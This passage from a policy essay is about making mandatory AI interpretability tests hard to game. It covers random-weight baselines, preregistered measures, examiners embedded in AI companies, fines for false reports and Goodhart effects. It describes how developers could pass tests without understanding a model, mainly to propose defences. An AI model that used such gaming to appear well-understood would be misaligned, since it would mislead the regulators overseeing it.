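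Keeping the test data secret also doesn't make an invalid measure valid. A random network would do about as well on a secret collection of ordinary text as on a public one. A regulator should first run every proposed test on a copy of the model with random weights and drop any test that the copy passes. This takes little compute because the copy needs no training.

Rotating the tests limits how much a developer can learn from its failures, but a new test may be harder or easier than the last one. Two equally well-understood models could then get different results in different years, and the developer that failed would have a good case in court. Examiners could run each new test on the same few reference models and use the results to set the pass mark. They could also publish retired tests, which would help researchers and expose bad measures.

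The study of symbolic matching used another safeguard, a rule set before the results were known. The paper would keep its title if learned features clearly beat random ones in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random features did about as well in at least 8, the paper would describe its contribution differently. Developers could likewise register their measures and pass marks before examining a new model, so that they couldn't try five measures and report only one.

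### Examiners inside the companies

Outsiders can check training records and count failed attempts only if the developer gives them access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

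OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

In METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. Interpretability findings might need similar redactions, since a full account of how a frontier model works could help a rival build one.

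A government examiner could read the unredacted version, as a bank examiner reads accounts that the public never sees. The company's limits on what outsiders could publish would then matter less. The regulator could also publish its decision and its reasons without releasing the technical details.

Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, so examiners who want to be invited back have some reason to be tactful, as carmakers' testing laboratories did. The field is also small. METR examines both companies, and Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, has taken investment from Anthropic. A law could reduce these conflicts of interest by giving examiners a right of access that companies couldn't withdraw and paying them from a fee on all developers.

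Resident examiners can find out whether a developer trained against a test, dropped unflattering measures or needed many attempts to pass. But access alone doesn't let them determine whether an explanation is right. If every available measure is poor, they can only report that the developer used a poor measure honestly.

### Penalties for false reports

A penalty deters lying only if the expected fine exceeds the gain:

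chance of detection × fine > gain from the false report

In the earlier example, releasing new models one quarter sooner was worth $1.8 billion in revenue to a company of Anthropic's size. If regulators catch one false report in ten, the fine would have to exceed $18 billion to outweigh that gain. New York's law allows at most $3 million for a repeated breach. The EU's limit of 3 percent of turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's latest annualized revenue, so the expected fine would be about $200 million.

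Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising the fine. If resident examiners caught nine in ten false reports, a fine of just over $2 billion would be enough. Personal liability for the executives who sign the reports and damage to the company's reputation would add to the deterrent.

But most of the ways described here to pass a test without understanding the model involve no false statement. A developer can truthfully report a score of 0.90 even if a partly random tool scores almost as high. The law could make penalties for misreporting more useful by requiring developers to disclose every measure they tried, every failed attempt, and every way information from the model's internals influenced its training. A developer that gamed the test would then have to make a false statement to hide it.

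### When a flawed score still helps

An imperfect measure can still push a field forward. Orgad and colleagues call shared benchmarks a "forcing function" that interpretability lacks, and a mandatory test would provide one. In computer vision, researchers competing on benchmarks moved from recognizing handwritten digits to classifying ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories.

Years of heavy competition for ImageNet scores still produced better models. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.

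*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) similarly says that scientists who compare AI models with brains have avoided the problem Goodhart described, partly because they commonly use several measures at once. But those scientists did not need to pass a test to release a billion-dollar product, so their experience may not apply to AI developers.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a mathematical result that helps explain when chasing a score works. Suppose that a tool's score is the sum of two things:

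score = real understanding + error

If very large scoring errors are rarer than very large gains in understanding, the tools with the highest scores will tend to be good ones. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores will come mostly from errors, and raising the score further won't improve understanding. In the worst case, understanding falls as the score rises. An explanation tool that can score well by copying the text in front of it can easily produce large scoring errors.

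Regulators could find out which case they were in by giving developers a second test that doesn't count toward approval and that nobody has prepared for:

share of the gain that is real = improvement on the second test ÷ improvement on the required test

On Europe's roads, official emissions fell by 50 grams per kilometer and estimated emissions in real use fell by 15, so about 30 percent of the official reduction appeared in real use. For interpretability, the second test could be a new auditing game in which one team uses tools that passed the required test and the other can only talk to the model. If required scores rose for three years but the team with the tools found no more planted faults than before, the rule would be achieving little beyond higher scores. If that team's lead grew, it would be good evidence of real progress, especially if developers also began using the tools to fix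 faults that customers had complained about.

A legislator who mainly wants more research could accept a share of 30 percent, because some of the money would still fund better methods. But a certificate that lets a developer release a dangerous model depends on how well people understand that model on the day of release. If the developer passed the test without understanding the model, years of improvement in methods don't make that release safer.
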